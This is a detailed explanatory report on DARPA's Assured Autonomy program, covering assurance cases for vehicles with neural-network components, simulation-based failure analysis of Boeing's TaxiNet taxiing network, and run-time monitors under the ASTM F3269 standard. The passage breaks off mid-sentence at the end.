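# DARPA's Assured Autonomy program: assuring vehicles and aircraft that contain machine-learned components

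## The safety problem DARPA posed and how the program was organized

Assured Autonomy was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. DARPA announced it in 2017 and ran it until about 2022. The program dealt with vehicles that have machine-learned parts, such as an aircraft that follows a taxiway by camera or an underwater vehicle that navigates by itself along a structure on the seabed. Engineers have long known how to argue that ordinary control software is safe enough to fly or drive. That argument fails when steering depends on sensor data processed by a neural network, a program whose behavior comes from training on data rather than hand-written rules. DARPA paid companies and universities to develop a new argument, build software tools for it, and test the tools in simulators and on real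 vehicles.

DARPA announced the Assured Autonomy program on August 16, 2017 (DARPA, 2017). Sandeep Neema, a program manager in the agency's Information Innovation Office, led it. His slides for prospective bidders, *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), described the safety problem and the program's plan for addressing it.

### How engineers argue that software is safe

Before a regulator or a military buyer lets a vehicle operate, its maker has to give reasons for thinking it safe. Engineers first write requirements for what the system must do and what it must never do. They then design and build the system to meet those requirements, test it, and finally hand over the test reports and other engineering records. An *assurance case* combines all of this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe or fit for a stated use. Narrower claims support a broad claim at the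 top, and each of the narrowest claims rests on a piece of evidence.

Working with models makes the evidence stronger. Engineers describe the vehicle and its controller mathematically before building either, and then analyze the description. Simulation runs the model through many situations, while formal verification proves that the model has a stated property in every situation the model covers. According to Neema, only the accuracy of the models and the coverage of the tests limit the resulting case, but the approach applies only to systems that do not learn and that operate in well-characterized environments. A year and a half later, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) gave the same limit for the state of the art.

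Neema illustrated the limit with two braking systems. In his first example, manual brake-by-wire, engineers can assure safety. The driver presses a pedal, and electronics carry the command to the brakes. A short specification can state how much force the controller must apply for a given pedal input, and within how many milliseconds. His second example was automated brake-by-wire for collision avoidance, in which a vision sensor and a trained neural network handle perception and an adaptive controller learns how the car responds. He wrote that nobody could provide safety assurance for this system.

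A small assurance case for the automated brake shows the difficulty. Suppose the maker claims that a car traveling at 50 km/h on a dry road in daylight will stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The figures here are invented but realistic. The car covers 13.9 meters a second, so if the system takes half a second to react, the car travels about 7 meters before the brakes act. If the brakes then slow it by 7 meters per second every second, it travels another 14 meters before stopping, for a total of 21. A system that starts reacting when the obstacle is 25 meters away therefore has 4 meters to spare.

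| Claim | Evidence | Holds only while |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops before it reaches the obstacle | The three claims below and the arithmetic that joins them | Every condition below holds |
| Full braking stops the car within 14 meters | Track tests and a physical model of the car | The road is dry and the tires are sound |
| Full braking begins within half a second of the obstacle coming within 25 meters, if the network reports it | Proof about the controller's code, timing tests | The processor and the brake electronics work |
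| The camera network reports every obstacle in the lane by the time it is 25 meters away | Tests on labeled images | The live images resemble the test images |

Ordinary methods can support the claims about the brakes and the controller. The claim about the camera network is where the case comes apart.

### Where a trained network breaks the argument

Nobody can write the camera network's specification. A brake controller's correct output is given by a formula over a few numbers, but the camera network takes in a grid of pixels, and no one can state mathematically which grids show a stopped car. Without such a statement, engineers cannot prove that the network reports every obstacle. They can still prove narrower properties, for instance that small changes to one particular image leave the network's answer unchanged.

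Exhaustive testing cannot solve the problem either. Even a small grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with about 24,000 digits. Almost all of these are noise, but the images that matter, covering every road, light, vehicle and kind of dirt on the lens, are still far too many to list. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*, which describes one project within the program, notes that training data cannot cover every case, yet people need to know that the system works safely.

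A component that keeps learning after deployment is even harder to assure, because it soon differs from the software that engineers tested. On the program's web page, *Assured Autonomy*, DARPA complained that current assurance approaches assume a deployed system does not learn and evolve, and that most safety standards were written for systems with a human in control. Civil aviation rules firmly embed such an assumption. Collins Aerospace, one of the program's contractors, explains on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the program's software website, that certification expects engineers to specify a component's correct behavior completely, and to verify it, before it operates. Military buyers also refer to the civil process. *Assured Learning*, from Galois, another contractor, calls it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to get current neural networks into a flight control loop under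 the civil guidelines.

Showing that a machine is safe by measuring its accident rate, rather than by arguing from its components, takes an impractical amount of driving. The announcement discusses this approach under the name "equivalent levels of safety", meaning that the machine has no more accidents per mile than a human driver. If fatal crashes come at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below r needs that chance to be under 5 percent, and so needs about 3/r miles without a fatal crash. For a rate of one per 100 million miles, that is 300 million miles. Showing that the machine beats a human driver by a modest margin takes many more. Neema quoted an estimate of 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion from a 2016 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The count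 also has to start again whenever the software changes, which rules the method out for anything that learns as it drives.

Simulated miles are cheaper, but DARPA held that they give very little confidence about rare, catastrophic events. That seems right, because such events tend to come from situations the simulator's builders didn't think to include.

Most safety standards prescribe a process of reviews, tests and record-keeping. Neema favored a safety argument that starts from an explicit goal and asks for evidence that the system meets it. DARPA called this approach only "arguably" more suitable for systems that learn, and the hedge is fair, since the approach depends on finding good evidence. But the goal can stay the same when the software changes, with the evidence updated to match.

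### Continual assurance and conditional evidence

In DARPA's program, a *learning-enabled component* (LEC) is a part of a system whose behavior comes from training on data, usually a neural network. A *learning-enabled cyber-physical system* is a physical system under computer control that contains at least one LEC. DARPA deliberately kept these definitions broad so that tools would carry over from one learning method to another. They cover classifiers trained on labeled examples, control policies learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and algorithms that learn how a vehicle responds to its controls.

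The program's aim was *continual assurance*. Under DARPA's definition, engineers vouch for a system's safety and correct functioning "provisionally at design time", then keep checking, revising and re-evaluating that assurance during operation, as the system and its surroundings change. Unlike a conventional assurance case, which is finished when the vehicle ships, continual assurance depends on conditions that onboard software keeps checking.

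Neema's slides distinguish two kinds of evidence. Methods that work for conventional systems yield plain evidence. The same kinds of method, adapted to learning-enabled systems, yield *conditional evidence*, which holds only while stated assumptions about the system and its surroundings hold. *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* (2018), from HRL Laboratories, a research company jointly owned by Boeing and General Motors, gives an example. A proof that a car will not skid off the road needs assumptions about friction, tire condition and tire response. The proof guarantees the car's behavior as long as those assumptions are true, and part of monitoring is tracking whether they are.

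In the braking example, suppose rain reduces the car's deceleration to 4 meters per second every second. From 50 km/h, the car now needs 31 meters to stop, 7 for reaction and 24 for braking, but the system reacts at a distance of 25 meters. The top claim is now false, although nothing has broken and every test report is still accurate. A *run-time monitor*, software that checks during operation whether an assumption or safety limit still holds, could detect the loss of grip. The car could then slow to 30 km/h, from which it can stop in about 13 meters even in the wet, making the claim true again. A *dynamic assurance case* is an assurance case with parts that software re-evaluates from live data in this way.

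A related design is *run-time assurance*, in which monitors can switch control from an untrusted component to a simpler, trusted one. The neural network drives until a monitor raises an alarm. Then a conventional controller, which engineers can verify with older methods, slows or stops the vehicle.

All this moves the burden of proof somewhere else, and it helps to see where. Write A for the assumptions behind the design-time evidence. The chance of a crash is then at most

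P(crash while A holds) + P(A fails and no monitor detects it) + P(A fails, a monitor detects it, and the vehicle crashes anyway).

A design-time proof can only reduce the chance of a crash while A holds. When A fails, safety depends on the quality of the monitors and on whether the vehicle has a safe fallback, such as stopping, which is possible for a taxiing aircraft but not for one in flight. The monitor also has to raise its alarm early enough for the fallback to work, and a design-time proof that leaves out the monitor's delay doesn't show whether it will.

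Another difficulty for the camera network is that A is vague. A dry road is a physical condition that a car can estimate from wheel slip, but there is no agreed measure of whether the live images resemble the test images. Researchers call an input unlike a component's training data an *out-of-distribution input*, and they build statistical detectors for such inputs. These detectors can miss a dangerous image or reject a harmless one, so evidence that depends on them has its own error rate.

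DARPA also softened its stated goal somewhat over time. Neema promised in slides to guarantee safety properties in "adversarial environments", but the March 2019 budget document refers to "uncertain environments". The difference is considerable because rain or darkness can make an environment uncertain without an adversary searching for inputs that fool the network.

### Four technical areas

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas, which it numbered TA1 to TA4. Neema specified what each should hand to the others.

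*Design for assurance* (TA1) covered the engineering work done before the vehicle moves. DARPA asked for ways to model learned components, proofs about systems that contain them, and simulations that provoke unanticipated behavior. Two techniques are common in this kind of work. *Reachability analysis* computes a set that contains every state a system can reach from given starting states. If the set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe from those starts, provided the model is right. *Falsification* is an automated search for conditions under which a system violates its specification. Any violation it finds is a real flaw in the simulated system, but finding none does not prove that the system meets its specification. Both techniques are most informative when applied to the *closed loop*, the full cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and the vehicle's response, because it shows whether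 later readings correct a network's small errors or the errors add up and may do serious harm.

TA1 was also supposed to generate monitors automatically from the design. A proof depends on assumptions, and someone has to turn each of them into a check that runs on the vehicle. If engineers do that by hand, the monitor's checks can stop matching the proof's assumptions.

*Assurance monitoring and control* (TA2) covered software that runs during operation. Some monitors were meant to enforce hard safety limits, and others to detect when the surroundings no longer resembled the training data. TA2 also included safety-aware learning, which builds safety limits into the learning process so that a component doesn't learn dangerous behavior. Neema told bidders that TA2 teams would have to coordinate closely with TA1 teams, because the conditions to monitor might come from the TA1 analysis.

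*Dynamic assurance* (TA3) was to combine the results. Assurance cases are usually written in prose and diagrams for a human reviewer. A computer can re-evaluate an assurance case during a mission only if it has a formal meaning, so that a change in one piece of evidence has a definite effect on the claims it supports. TA3 researchers were to define that meaning, including some measure of confidence, and to find algorithms fast enough to re-evaluate the case on board.

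Each contractor for *integration and experimentation platforms* (TA4) provided a vehicle or a simulator of one, added learned components to it, and wrote challenge problems for the tool developers. Everything on the platform, including the sensors, had to be unclassified. DARPA barred companies chosen for TA4 from holding contracts in the other three areas, even as subcontractors, which kept the people who wrote the problems separate from the tool developers.

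Under the plan, TA4 gives the other teams platform descriptions and challenge problems. TA1 analyzes the design and passes on evidence, much of it conditional. TA2 adds monitors for the conditions, producing what Neema calls "monitored evidence". TA3 builds the evidence and monitors into an assurance case, which goes back to TA4 and onto the vehicle with the monitors. In the braking example, TA1 supplies the proof that the car stops in time on a dry road, TA2 supplies the wet-road detector, and TA3 supplies the software that withdraws the claim at 50 km/h and restores it at 30 km/h.

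In an overview written for the tools portal late in the program, Barve (2021) describes much the same division. He writes that the run-time technologies keep the system "within or close to analyzed behavior". A proof covers behavior inside the analyzed set, but it may not apply to behavior that is only close to that set.

### Phases, contracts and management

DARPA planned a four-year program with phases of 18, 15 and 15 months. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft* (2017) describes the first phase as initial research and tool development, the second as enhancement, and the third as maturation and demonstration on the platforms. Neema set numerical targets for each phase, including the size of the systems that teams should be able to verify and the share of a vehicle's computing resources that monitors could use.

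He sketched a program around an autonomous surface ship to show bidders what the phases might look like. In Phase 1, the ship would learn to recognize other vessels and predict their behavior under the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. In Phase 2, it would learn tactics for pursuing a fleeing vessel. In Phase 3, it would learn the dynamics of the vessel it was pursuing and of its own hull. Only Phase 3 included a physical test, on a surrogate vessel. The actual program used no such ship, and teams began physical tests much sooner, using an aircraft and an off-road vehicle in Phase 1.

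DARPA posted the solicitation on August 18, 2017, with proposals due in mid-October, according to HigherGov's *Assured Autonomy* (2017). It received 34 proposals. The Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, handled the contracts, which started in the spring of 2018. HRL Laboratories got $9.96 million for work on design evidence, monitoring and dynamic assurance cases, according to HigherGov's *FA875018C0092*. DARPA had encouraged proposals that combined these areas but did not require them. Rockwell Collins, which became part of Collins Aerospace, got $7.78 million, as AFCEA's *Air Force Research Laboratory Examining Autonomous Cyber Systems* reports. Vanderbilt University got $7.2 million. The research institute SRI got $2.02 million, according to its *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*. DARPA budgeted $15.7 million for the whole program in fiscal 2018, $17.52 million in 2019 and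 $25.55 million in 2020.

DARPA wanted the program to produce publicly available tools for commercial as well as military designers. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* describes a release through CPS-VO, an online platform for researchers who work on cyber-physical systems, and a planned second release through the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

### Teams, tools and platforms

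In his slides, Neema anticipated two test platforms, enough to show that the tools did not depend on one kind of vehicle. In a May 21 interview with Inside Defense, early in the program, he described testbeds from Northrop Grumman and Boeing, including a modified Cessna from Boeing. By the end of Phase 1 there was a third platform. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists the evaluation team leaders as Boeing for air, Northrop Grumman for underwater and the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center for land. Boeing's aircraft had to follow the centerline while taxiing and deal with obstacles. Northrop Grumman's vehicle had to inspect a structure on the seafloor without a map of the area. The Army supplied a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, which had to follow a planned path around obstacles.

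| Developer | Tools and methods | Phase 1 platform, where DARPA named one |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | VerifAI, a toolkit for designing and analyzing systems with learned components | Taxiing aircraft (Boeing) |
| Collins Aerospace, with Stanford University, Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota | Formal contracts between components, verification of neural networks, run-time monitors, machine-checkable assurance cases | Taxiing aircraft (Boeing) |
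| SGT Inc., a NASA contractor | AdvoCATE, NASA software for building and managing assurance cases | Taxiing aircraft (Boeing) |
| Vanderbilt University | ALC, a toolchain from system model to assurance case; NNV, a verifier for neural networks | Underwater vehicle (Northrop Grumman) |
| University of Pennsylvania | Verisig, a verifier for closed loops that contain a neural network | Underwater vehicle (Northrop Grumman) |
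| HRL Laboratories | ExACT, which combines computer-checked proofs with monitoring of their hypotheses | Polaris MRZR (Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center) |
| Galois, with Purdue University, the University of Texas at Austin, Oregon State University and Rice University | Training methods meant to yield provably correct networks, automatic test generation, monitors in the CoPilot language | – |
| SRI | TrinityAI, for resilience to attack and for decisions that people can interpret and audit | – |

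The table is incomplete. SAIL (2018), a research group at Imperial College London, also announced a grant from the program. NASA's *TC4 ARC Accomplishments* lists Boeing and DARPA among the users of AdvoCATE, which NASA's Ames Research Center identifies as one of its tools.

In DARPA's account of Phase 1, each developer tested its tools on a single vehicle. Those tests could show whether a tool worked on that vehicle, but they gave little evidence of whether it would work on another, which is why Neema wanted more than one platform.

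The program's finished software is mostly weighted toward formal verification. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists eight tools in that category, one for estimating confidence and one for assurance cases. Counting tools is a crude measure, since one assurance-case editor may serve everyone while each verifier handles only certain kinds of neural network. Still, the imbalance fits the state of the field in 2018, when methods for proving properties of small networks had begun to appear and almost nobody had tried to re-evaluate an assurance case on a moving vehicle.

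For Phase 2, Neema promised tools for larger systems, wider coverage of hazards, more robustness to changes in the environment and better responses when something goes wrong. William Martin had taken over as project lead by May 2022, according to DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's office for operational testing. Some of the work outlasted the four-year plan. Vanderbilt's contract, due to end in April 2022, ran until August 2024 and grew to $9.9 million, according to HigherGov's *FA875018C0089*. The Air Force laboratory extended HRL's contract to September 2024.

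## Finding failures in Boeing's taxiing network by simulation

As part of Assured Autonomy, Boeing built TaxiNet, an experimental system that uses a camera and a neural network to steer an aircraft along the centerline of a runway. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and two at Boeing ran it thousands of times in a flight simulator to find out when it fails, traced the failures to their causes and retrained the network. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues report the results in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

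### How TaxiNet steers

TaxiNet's camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each image, the network estimates the *cross-track error*, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centerline, and the *heading error*, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centerline. A hand-coded controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. The aircraft moves, the camera takes another image, and the cycle repeats.

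*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes the network that Boeing supplied to another team in the program. Its input is an image of 360 by 200 pixels in three color channels, or 216,000 numbers, and its output is two numbers. It has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a different TaxiNet, with 24 layers, and researchers at Stanford trained their own. A failure rate measured on one of these networks is weak evidence about the others. Researchers still use the taxiing problem as a benchmark, for example in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026).

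Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. How accurate the network has to be for that depends on the controller. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives a simple steering rule for the Stanford version:

steering angle = −0.74 × (estimated cross-track error) − 0.44 × (estimated heading error)

Under this rule, the aircraft stops turning when the two terms cancel. If the network's position estimate is always off by 1.5 meters in the same direction, the aircraft settles 1.5 meters from the centerline, where the estimated offset is zero. A constant error of 2.5 degrees in the heading estimate also shifts the aircraft by about 1.5 meters, since 0.44 × 2.5 / 0.74 is about 1.5. Errors that change sign from one image to the next have much less effect because the aircraft doesn't have time to respond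 to them.

The network's average error therefore isn't enough to determine whether the aircraft meets the requirement. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports average errors of 1.185 meters in position and 7.86 degrees in heading for one TaxiNet network. If the heading error were always in the same direction, the Stanford rule would leave the aircraft almost 5 meters off the line, but if it alternated between left and right, the aircraft might track the line well. Checking the requirement takes a closed-loop run, in which the network's estimates steer the aircraft.

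### Scenic, VerifAI and X-Plane

The Berkeley method needs a description of the conditions to test, a way of choosing among them and a simulator.

The description is written in Scenic, a programming language developed at Berkeley. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each execution draws one scene from it. The user can specify, for example, that all times of day between two limits are equally likely. According to *Scenic* (2020), the user can also impose constraints on the scenes.

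VerifAI (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, *VERIFAI*, 2019) chooses which conditions to simulate by searching a space of meaningful quantities, such as weather and position, instead of the space of pixels. The simulator can render a picture for every point in that space. VerifAI also works without a specification for the camera network, because it checks only where the vehicle ends up. In one of the paper's driving examples, a network had to estimate the distance to some traffic cones. The search found that the network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange, and the simulated vehicle changed lanes too late and crashed.

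VerifAI can pick its test points in several ways. Random sampling draws them independently. Halton sampling uses a fixed sequence that spreads them more evenly than random draws would. Cross-entropy sampling shifts the distribution toward conditions that produced failures in earlier runs. Scenic programs originally had fixed distributions, which ruled out cross-entropy sampling, so Fremont and colleagues extended the language with parameters that an outside sampler can set.

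They also connected VerifAI to X-Plane, a flight simulator that renders the camera images and calculates the aircraft's motion. A single test then goes as follows:

1. VerifAI chooses six values: the aircraft's position on the runway (two numbers), its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day.
2. X-Plane sets up the scene.
3. TaxiNet steers the simulated aircraft for 30 seconds.
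4. VerifAI scores the aircraft's path against the requirement and stores the score in a table beside the six values.

Even this small space is too large to test exhaustively. Ten settings for each of the five continuous quantities, combined with six cloud types, give 600,000 combinations. Testing them all would take 208 days of simulated taxiing.

### Scoring a run

The team wrote the requirement in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over stretches of time. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on", and ◇ with a time interval means "at some moment in that interval". Writing |CTE| for the size of the cross-track error in meters, Boeing's requirement is

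φ_always = □(|CTE| ≤ 1.5).

In many tests, the aircraft started as much as 8 meters from the centerline, so it broke this rule before it had moved. For these tests, the team used a weaker version:

φ_eventually = ◇[0,10] □(|CTE| ≤ 1.5).

The aircraft must get within 1.5 meters of the centerline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the run ends.

A formula like this is either true or false of a given run, which gives a search very little to go on. VerifAI therefore computes a *robustness* score, written ρ, that is positive when the run meets the requirement, negative when it doesn't, and larger the wider the margin. For φ_always, the score is 1.5 minus the largest cross-track error in the run. For φ_eventually, the standard definition reduces to

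ρ = 1.5 − (largest |CTE| between 10 and 30 seconds),

because the formula lets the aircraft use the full 10 seconds, and starting the check earlier can only add moments at which it might be too far out.

Suppose the aircraft starts 6 meters to the left, is 1.1 meters off after 10 seconds, and never strays more than 1.2 meters after that. Its score is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, a pass by 30 centimeters. If it instead drifts out to 4 meters at 25 seconds, the score is −2.5. A third run that strays at most 1.6 meters after the first 10 seconds scores −0.1. The second and third runs both fail, but the scores distinguish a narrow failure from a large one, and a sampler such as cross-entropy can use the difference to choose which cases to simulate next.

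### The first 4,000 runs

Boeing gave the Berkeley team a trained network without describing its training images, so the team didn't know what those images didn't cover. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned how Boeing had trained the network, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. All the published figures come from this second round, but the qualitative results were the same in both.

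The Scenic program for the first experiment covered ordinary daytime conditions, with the time drawn uniformly between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Two-thirds of the runs had no rain, and the rest had rain at 25 to 100 percent of the simulator's maximum. The aircraft started up to 8 meters to either side of the centerline, up to 2,000 meters down the runway and pointing up to 30 degrees off the runway's direction. The team chose these limits so that the aircraft could always reach the centerline within 10 seconds if it steered well.

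TaxiNet met the weaker requirement in 55.2 percent of more than 4,000 random runs. In 9.1 percent, the aircraft left the runway. In the other roughly 36 percent, it stayed on the runway but missed the 1.5-meter band or drifted out of it.

With this many random runs, the 55.2 percent success rate has a sampling error of only about 1.5 percentage points either way. But the rate applies to the conditions in the Scenic program, which makes dawn as likely as noon and routinely starts the aircraft several meters off the centerline and at an angle to it. An aircraft that starts lined up on the centerline might do better. The result shows that the network copes poorly with ordinary variety, but it doesn't predict how often a real aircraft would fail.

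### Tracing the failures to their causes

The team plotted the scores in the table against each of the six quantities, and several patterns stood out.

TaxiNet tracked the centerline in almost every late-morning run but consistently failed in the early morning, which the team attributed to dim light.

Position along the runway mattered only between about 1,350 and 1,500 meters, where the aircraft veered off the runway. Scores there were around −30, which corresponds to more than 31 meters from the centerline. The airport map shows that another runway crosses the test runway at about 1,450 meters, and in the simulated images the test runway's centerline and edge markings disappear there.

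The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 a.m., TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did worse under the clear sky. Bright light couldn't explain the afternoon errors, since the network did very well at noon. The researchers compared images from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter.

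They tested this explanation directly by holding the aircraft's position fixed, removing the clouds, and varying only the time of day. They ran this series twice, once normally and once with X-Plane's shadows switched off. The scores swung widely through the afternoon in the normal series, but the swings disappeared without shadows. This is much better evidence than the plots, because the two series differed only in the shadows.

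To find out which component was at fault, the team repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position and heading from the simulator instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the controller works when its inputs are right, and the failures came from the network's errors. A different controller might have tolerated some of those errors, but this experiment didn't test that.

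### Retraining the network

The simplest repair was to train a new network on images drawn from the Scenic program used for testing. The team used the same number of images and the same training settings as for the original network, so any improvement had to come from the choice of images. They then tried two variations, one that spread the images evenly with Halton sampling and one that concentrated them where the network still failed.

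| Network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original TaxiNet | 55% | 9.1% |
| New images, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| New images, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| New images, concentrated on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. If each figure comes from about 4,000 runs, the difference between 82 and 83 percent could be chance variation between runs, but the fall from 3.9 to 0.6 percent in runs that left the runway is too large for that. However, Fremont and colleagues report only one network for each set of images, so random variation in training may account for part of that fall.

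The Halton-trained network still had trouble at the intersection. For the last network in the table, the team rewrote the Scenic program to raise the share of starting positions between 1,200 and 1,600 meters from 20 to 50 percent. They also raised the share in the first 400 meters from 20 to 35 percent, because the network had trouble there too. The new network rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed several meters from the centerline there, and it did worse than the other two retrained networks over the rest of the runway. The number of images was fixed, so adding pictures of the intersection left fewer of other parts of the runway. Images taken at the intersection may also not contain enough information to place the aircraft within 1.5 meters, in which case no amount of training would help.

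VerifAI could find where failures clustered without a person reading the plots. Starting from the general program, cross-entropy sampling concentrated on failures after about 1,200 runs of the randomly sampled network. It put about 79 percent of its probability between 1,400 and 1,600 meters and another 16 percent between 1,200 and 1,400.

Training the network on more images like those it had failed on did not improve it, contrary to what one might expect. The team took the network that scored 82 percent and trained it further on its old images plus 20 percent more. Its score rose to 85 percent when the extra images came from the general Scenic program, stayed at 82 percent when they came from the failure distribution that cross-entropy sampling had found, and fell to 73 percent when they showed only the intersection.

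Fremont and colleagues call the remaining 14 percent failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", but note that TaxiNet is a prototype not intended for deployment. They completed only one round of testing and retraining, and suggest further rounds, more images and a more complex network. A network this unreliable could steer an aircraft only under supervision, and other teams in the program built monitors to provide it.

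The table also shows improvement only on fresh samples of the training conditions, because the training images and the test runs came from the same Scenic program and the same runway. The tests did not measure how the new networks would perform at another airport.

### What the search can and cannot establish

VerifAI's search is a form of falsification. It gives the conditions that reproduce each failure it finds, but finding none would not prove that there are none. By the same calculation as for crash-free miles, 4,000 random runs without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate under the Scenic program was below 3/4,000, or 0.075 percent. A failure that occurs on average once in 10,000 runs would have about a two in three chance of not appearing in 4,000 random runs. The calculation doesn't apply when a sampler uses earlier results to choose later runs, because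 those runs are not independent draws from the program. In its account of Phase 1, DARPA credits Berkeley and the other teams working with Boeing with technologies capable of "provably enhancing system safety", but "provably" is the wrong word for VerifAI's contribution, which was testing.

Chakraborty and Bansal later studied the Stanford version in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022). They found starting positions from which the network mistook a painted marking at the side of the runway for the centerline and steered the aircraft off the edge. When they covered the marking with a runway-colored patch, the aircraft taxied successfully. The failure was hard to find by random simulation, which needed 145 runs on average to hit it once.

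Researchers recorded the steering command at about a million combinations of position and heading, then calculated backward from the runway's edges to find the starting states from which the aircraft would leave the runway. This took about 6.5 hours, while simulating a full run from every point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. The search is more systematic, but its result is still an approximation built from simulated images at sampled points. Ruling out every failure requires a mathematical description of the images the camera can produce, and without one, networks like TaxiNet remained unproven.

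The causes of failure also differ between networks. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) found that the aircraft's shadow and cloud had little effect on the Stanford version. At some positions it did better at night, when the misleading marking was too dark to see. They warn that retraining can introduce new failures, so engineers have to search again after each change. Berkeley's network with the extra intersection images, for example, lost accuracy elsewhere on the runway.

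Fremont and colleagues describe their failures as "meaningful counterexamples that could easily arise in the real world", and say that the complete system fails, not just the network's estimate. This is their reply to the objection that a search can always find some input that defeats a neural network. Researchers have long known that tiny changes to an image's pixels can do so, even changes that no camera would record. The reply is convincing for the causes they identified, because real runways cross and aircraft cast shadows on sunny afternoons. Their tests also don't count an error as a failure if the rest of the loop corrects it.

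The simulation results indicate how often and how badly a real aircraft would fail only to the extent that X-Plane renders the scene faithfully. X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25 percent, so the Scenic program starts there and light rain went untested. All the results for the retrained networks also come from the simulator.

The best available check on the method's realism is a study of a self-driving car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used Scenic and VerifAI to simulate the car turning right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road. They repeated seven of the 1,294 simulated tests on a test track with a dummy pedestrian, for 23 runs in all. Of the eight runs of tests that were unsafe in simulation, five were unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of tests that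 were safe in simulation, 14 were safe on the track. In the other, the car came within 1.94 meters of the dummy, measured between their centers, compared with 5.85 meters in simulation. The researchers concluded that the simulator was useful for choosing track tests but "not yet accurate enough" to give guarantees by itself.

Even this is weak support in TaxiNet's case, because the experiment hardly tested whether a network reacts to a rendered image as it would to a photograph. The car detected obstacles by lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and the researchers blamed perception for only one of the six unsafe runs. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) describes a way to examine that question, which is to use a Scenic program to search labeled data for scenes that match a simulated scenario. For TaxiNet, that would mean collecting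 photographs of real runways with afternoon shadows and comparing the network's estimates with the aircraft's surveyed position.

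## Monitors that slow or stop the taxiing aircraft

Even after retraining, Boeing's taxiing network missed its requirement in 14 percent of simulated runs. Engineers at Collins Aerospace accepted that the network would sometimes be wrong and added software that independently estimates the aircraft's position, then slows or stops the aircraft before it can leave the pavement.

### The Simplex architecture

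This is run-time assurance, which engineers also call the *Simplex architecture*. It predates the networks it now supervises. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues on upgrading control systems safely while they run. Lui Sha brought the idea to aerospace in 2001, under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". The unverified controller runs the machine most of the time, so the verified backup can be slow or clumsy as long as it is safe.

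Monitors appeal to aviation developers because neural networks cannot satisfy a rule in DO-178C, the civil guideline for airborne software. Developers must show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. To check for anything else, they run tests derived from the requirements and look for code that no test exercised, since such code may contain a function that nobody asked for. They can learn almost nothing about a neural network this way, because its code is mostly multiplication and addition, and a single image exercises nearly all of it. The network's behavior depends on millions of trained numbers, none of which an engineer can trace to a requirement. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) therefore bases the guarantee on the architecture around the network, in which monitors and a backup keep the network from endangering the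 aircraft if it does something unexpected.

### The ASTM standard

Collins followed ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft that ASTM International published in September 2017. In the standard, the unverified part is the *complex function* and the backup is the *recovery function*. An input manager checks sensor data before the monitor or the backup uses it.

The complex function is exempt from the usual assurance process, but according to Nagarajan and colleagues, the other parts need the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own. If steering is critical enough to require the strictest level, the monitor, the switch and the backup must all meet it. The 2017 edition also prohibits using a complex function as the only available means of control.

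Engineers who follow the standard set an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside it. The threshold must be far enough inside for the monitor to detect a problem, the switch to act and the backup to finish its maneuver before the aircraft reaches the outer limit. The calculation of that distance has to include every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

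A revised edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, followed in 2021 with an explicit rule for where an aircraft may rely on the design. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the sets of conditions in which each recovery function demonstrably keeps the aircraft safe, and M₁, M₂ and so on the sets in which each monitor demonstrably detects trouble. The covered conditions are then

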